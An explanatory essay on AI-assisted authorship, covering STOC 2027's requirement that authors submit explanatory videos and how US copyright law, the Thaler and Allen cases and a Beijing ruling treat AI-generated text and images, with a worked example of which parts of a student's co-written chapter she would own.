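Courts usually discover that a lawyer didn't check a filing only after it has caused trouble. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, is trying to test authors beforehand. Its committee writes in *Explaining the New Policies* that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission to the 2027 conference therefore needs a video in which an author explains the work.

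Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper's video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show at least one listed author. Authors can use AI to prepare the slides or edit the recording, but a person must give the talk. If the authors don't upload a video, the conference treats the paper as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but they can reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

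STOC's rule tests whether an author understands a paper rather than who wrote it. The conference allows authors to use LLMs and asks them to disclose substantial use, but it requires all listed authors to be human and holds them fully responsible for the contents. An author whose AI found a proof can satisfy the rule by learning the proof well enough to explain it. This is sensible if the aim is to have someone at the conference who can discuss the result, and reviewers can judge a talk more easily than reconstruct months of chats.

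But a recording is an imperfect test of understanding. The committee worries about speakers who can't answer basic questions, and nobody can question a recording. An author could rehearse an AI-written script, and only one author from a large team has to appear. Someone who discovered the proof unaided but speaks badly could do worse than a fluent presenter who barely understands it. A ten-minute live conversation would be harder to fake, but much harder to organise for the 1,665 papers on STOC's public list. Even watching all the videos once would take about 550 to 830 hours.

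The committee calls these policies experiments and won't announce its decisions until February 2027, so there is no evidence yet of whether the videos help tell apart authors who understand their papers and those who don't. A teacher with 30 students can arrange the conversation more easily. If a student wants to close her town centre to cars, the teacher can ask what would change her mind, and then ask about her answer.

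### What US copyright law protects

US copyright protects original expression by a human being, and it requires very little creativity. It doesn't protect ideas or facts. Working hard on a text, being able to explain it, or having to answer for it doesn't give anyone copyright in it.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) is the most detailed official account of how this applies to AI. The Office registers copyrights, but courts can disagree with it. In its view, using AI to brainstorm or outline a work does not affect the writer's copyright if she then writes the work herself. For AI-generated text or images, the Office distinguishes three kinds of human contribution.

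The Office concludes that prompts alone don't make the user the author of the output, given the technology generally available in January 2025. It compares the user to someone who commissions a work. In an earlier dispute, an organisation had conceived a sculpture and given the sculptor detailed suggestions, but a court held that this didn't make the organisation an author. A prompt likewise conveys ideas and leaves much of the expression to the system. When the Office asked Google's Gemini for a cat in a robe reading a newspaper, the picture included an unrequested human hand holding the paper.

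According to the Office, revising a prompt repeatedly doesn't earn the user copyright in the output. It likens each revision to rolling the dice again, and says that accepting one of the results isn't the same as creating it.

A person who puts their own text or drawing into an AI system keeps copyright in any of their expression that remains perceptible in the output. One artist gave an AI a drawing of a masked face with roses and got back a realistic picture with the same outline and arrangement. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the artist's contribution but not the realistic lighting and other details the AI had added.

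**Human selection, arrangement and changes.** A person can also own a creative selection or arrangement of AI material, or creative changes to it. The Office registered a comic book on this basis. The registration covered the text a woman had written and her selection and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the AI-generated pictures. Choosing and arranging only two or three items usually isn't enough.

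The Office's conclusion about prompts is the most disputed. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told it that someone who gives an AI enough detail for the output to reflect her original conception should count as the author. Others compared prompting to Jackson Pollock's painting, since Pollock couldn't predict exactly where the paint would land. The Office replied that Pollock chose the colours and layers and applied the paint with his own movements, and that authorship depends on how far a person controls the work, not on whether she can predict the result.

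That reply is stronger for pictures than for writing, because a text prompt can contain sentences that reappear in the finished text but can't contain part of a picture. A writer who pastes in three rough paragraphs and asks for a smoother version has supplied expression as well as instructions, so the result should be treated as human work that the AI modified. Models have also become better at following instructions since January 2025. The Office accepts that greater user control could lead to a different conclusion, but adds that users may lose control if systems increasingly rewrite their prompts.

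#### The two court cases

Stephen Thaler tried to register copyright in an image that, by his own account, a machine had created without human involvement. The U.S. Copyright Office refused, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* a federal court upheld the refusal in 2023. The appeals court agreed, and by March 2026 the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case, leaving the refusal in place. Because the case concerned a work made without human involvement, it settles little for writers who do contribute something.

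*Allen v. Perlmutter* is closer to ordinary co-writing. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney and other software to make a picture called *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*. The Office would not register it unless he excluded the AI-generated material from his claim, which he refused to do, and he sued in a Colorado federal court in September 2024. No ruling seems to have been reported by late 2026. If Allen wins, the Office's position on prompts may have to change. (Perlmutter, in both cases, is Shira Perlmutter, sued as head of the Office.)

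#### A different decision in Beijing

In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court gave a user the kind of protection that Allen wants, holding that he owned the copyright in an image he had made with the AI system Stable Diffusion. He had selected more than 150 prompts and then adjusted the result, and the court concluded that the image reflected his own intellectual achievement and personal expression.

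The Chinese court agreed with the US Copyright Office that copyright requires a human author, but disagreed about whether choosing and refining prompts can be a form of self-expression. The ruling doesn't bind other Chinese courts, and it concerned an image, so it offers only limited guidance on text. Still, a writer could plausibly own an AI-assisted passage in one country and not in another.

### Which parts of a co-written chapter are protected

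Suppose the student then writes a book chapter about closing town centres to cars, and uses an AI differently for each part. Under the US Copyright Office's approach, the results would probably be as follows.

| Part of the chapter | What she owns |
|---|---|
| She describes her grandmother crossing the high street, and the AI corrects the spelling. | The whole passage |
| She asks for 600 words on the history of pedestrian streets and uses the result unchanged. | Nothing in that passage |
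| She writes about a bus journey in the first person, and the AI turns it into the third person. | Her own expression that is still recognisable, but not what the AI added |
| The AI drafts a section on shops, and she rewrites much of it. | Her creative changes, but not the AI text that remains |
| The AI writes 30 short descriptions of towns, and she picks 12 and arranges them to build an argument. | The selection and arrangement, if creative enough, but not the descriptions |
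| She thinks of the chapter's thesis herself. | Her wording of it, but not the idea |

A rival would infringe her copyright by copying the whole chapter, but not by copying only the history section or by arguing for the same thesis in different words. To register the chapter, she would have to disclose any AI material beyond a trivial amount and describe her own contribution, which would be much easier with a saved record.

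The section on shops and the arrangement of towns would both be borderline, because nobody has defined what percentage of changes is enough. The Beijing court's reasoning might also lead to a different result for the history section if she had refined it through many prompts, but not if she had accepted the first answer to a single request.

### Why there can be three different answers

The person who owns a text, the one who contributed most and the one who answers for it can all be different, because ownership, contribution and accountability serve different purposes. Copyright is meant to encourage human creativity. Perlmutter argued in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report* (2025) that protecting expression determined by a machine would undermine that goal. Measuring contributions helps show how a text came about. Accountability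 gives readers someone who must correct errors and has a reason to avoid them.

The head teacher's AI agent looked up the insurance terms and wrote the letter about the cancelled trip, contributing most of the content. The head teacher answers to the parents if the terms are wrong, perhaps together with the school. In the United States, probably nobody owns the sentences the AI wrote, and if she adds a paragraph as part of her job, the school would normally own that paragraph.

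A client who hires a human ghostwriter can acquire the copyright by contract and publish the book under her own name, which makes her both its owner and the person responsible for it. An AI has no copyright to transfer, so a person who publishes its unedited text can be responsible for it without owning it.

Copyright may also not cover what a writer considers her main contribution. A student who supplies the thesis and every argument, but has the AI write the essay from a list of them, may own almost none of it even though she did most of the thinking. She might own the essay if she instead took all its arguments from the AI and rewrote them in her own sentences.

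Owning more of a text therefore takes different work from being able to defend it. If the student rewrites the history section, she gains copyright in her new sentences, but they may still give a wrong date. Checking the date against a reliable source lets her answer for it with confidence, but if that is all she does, anyone can still copy the section.
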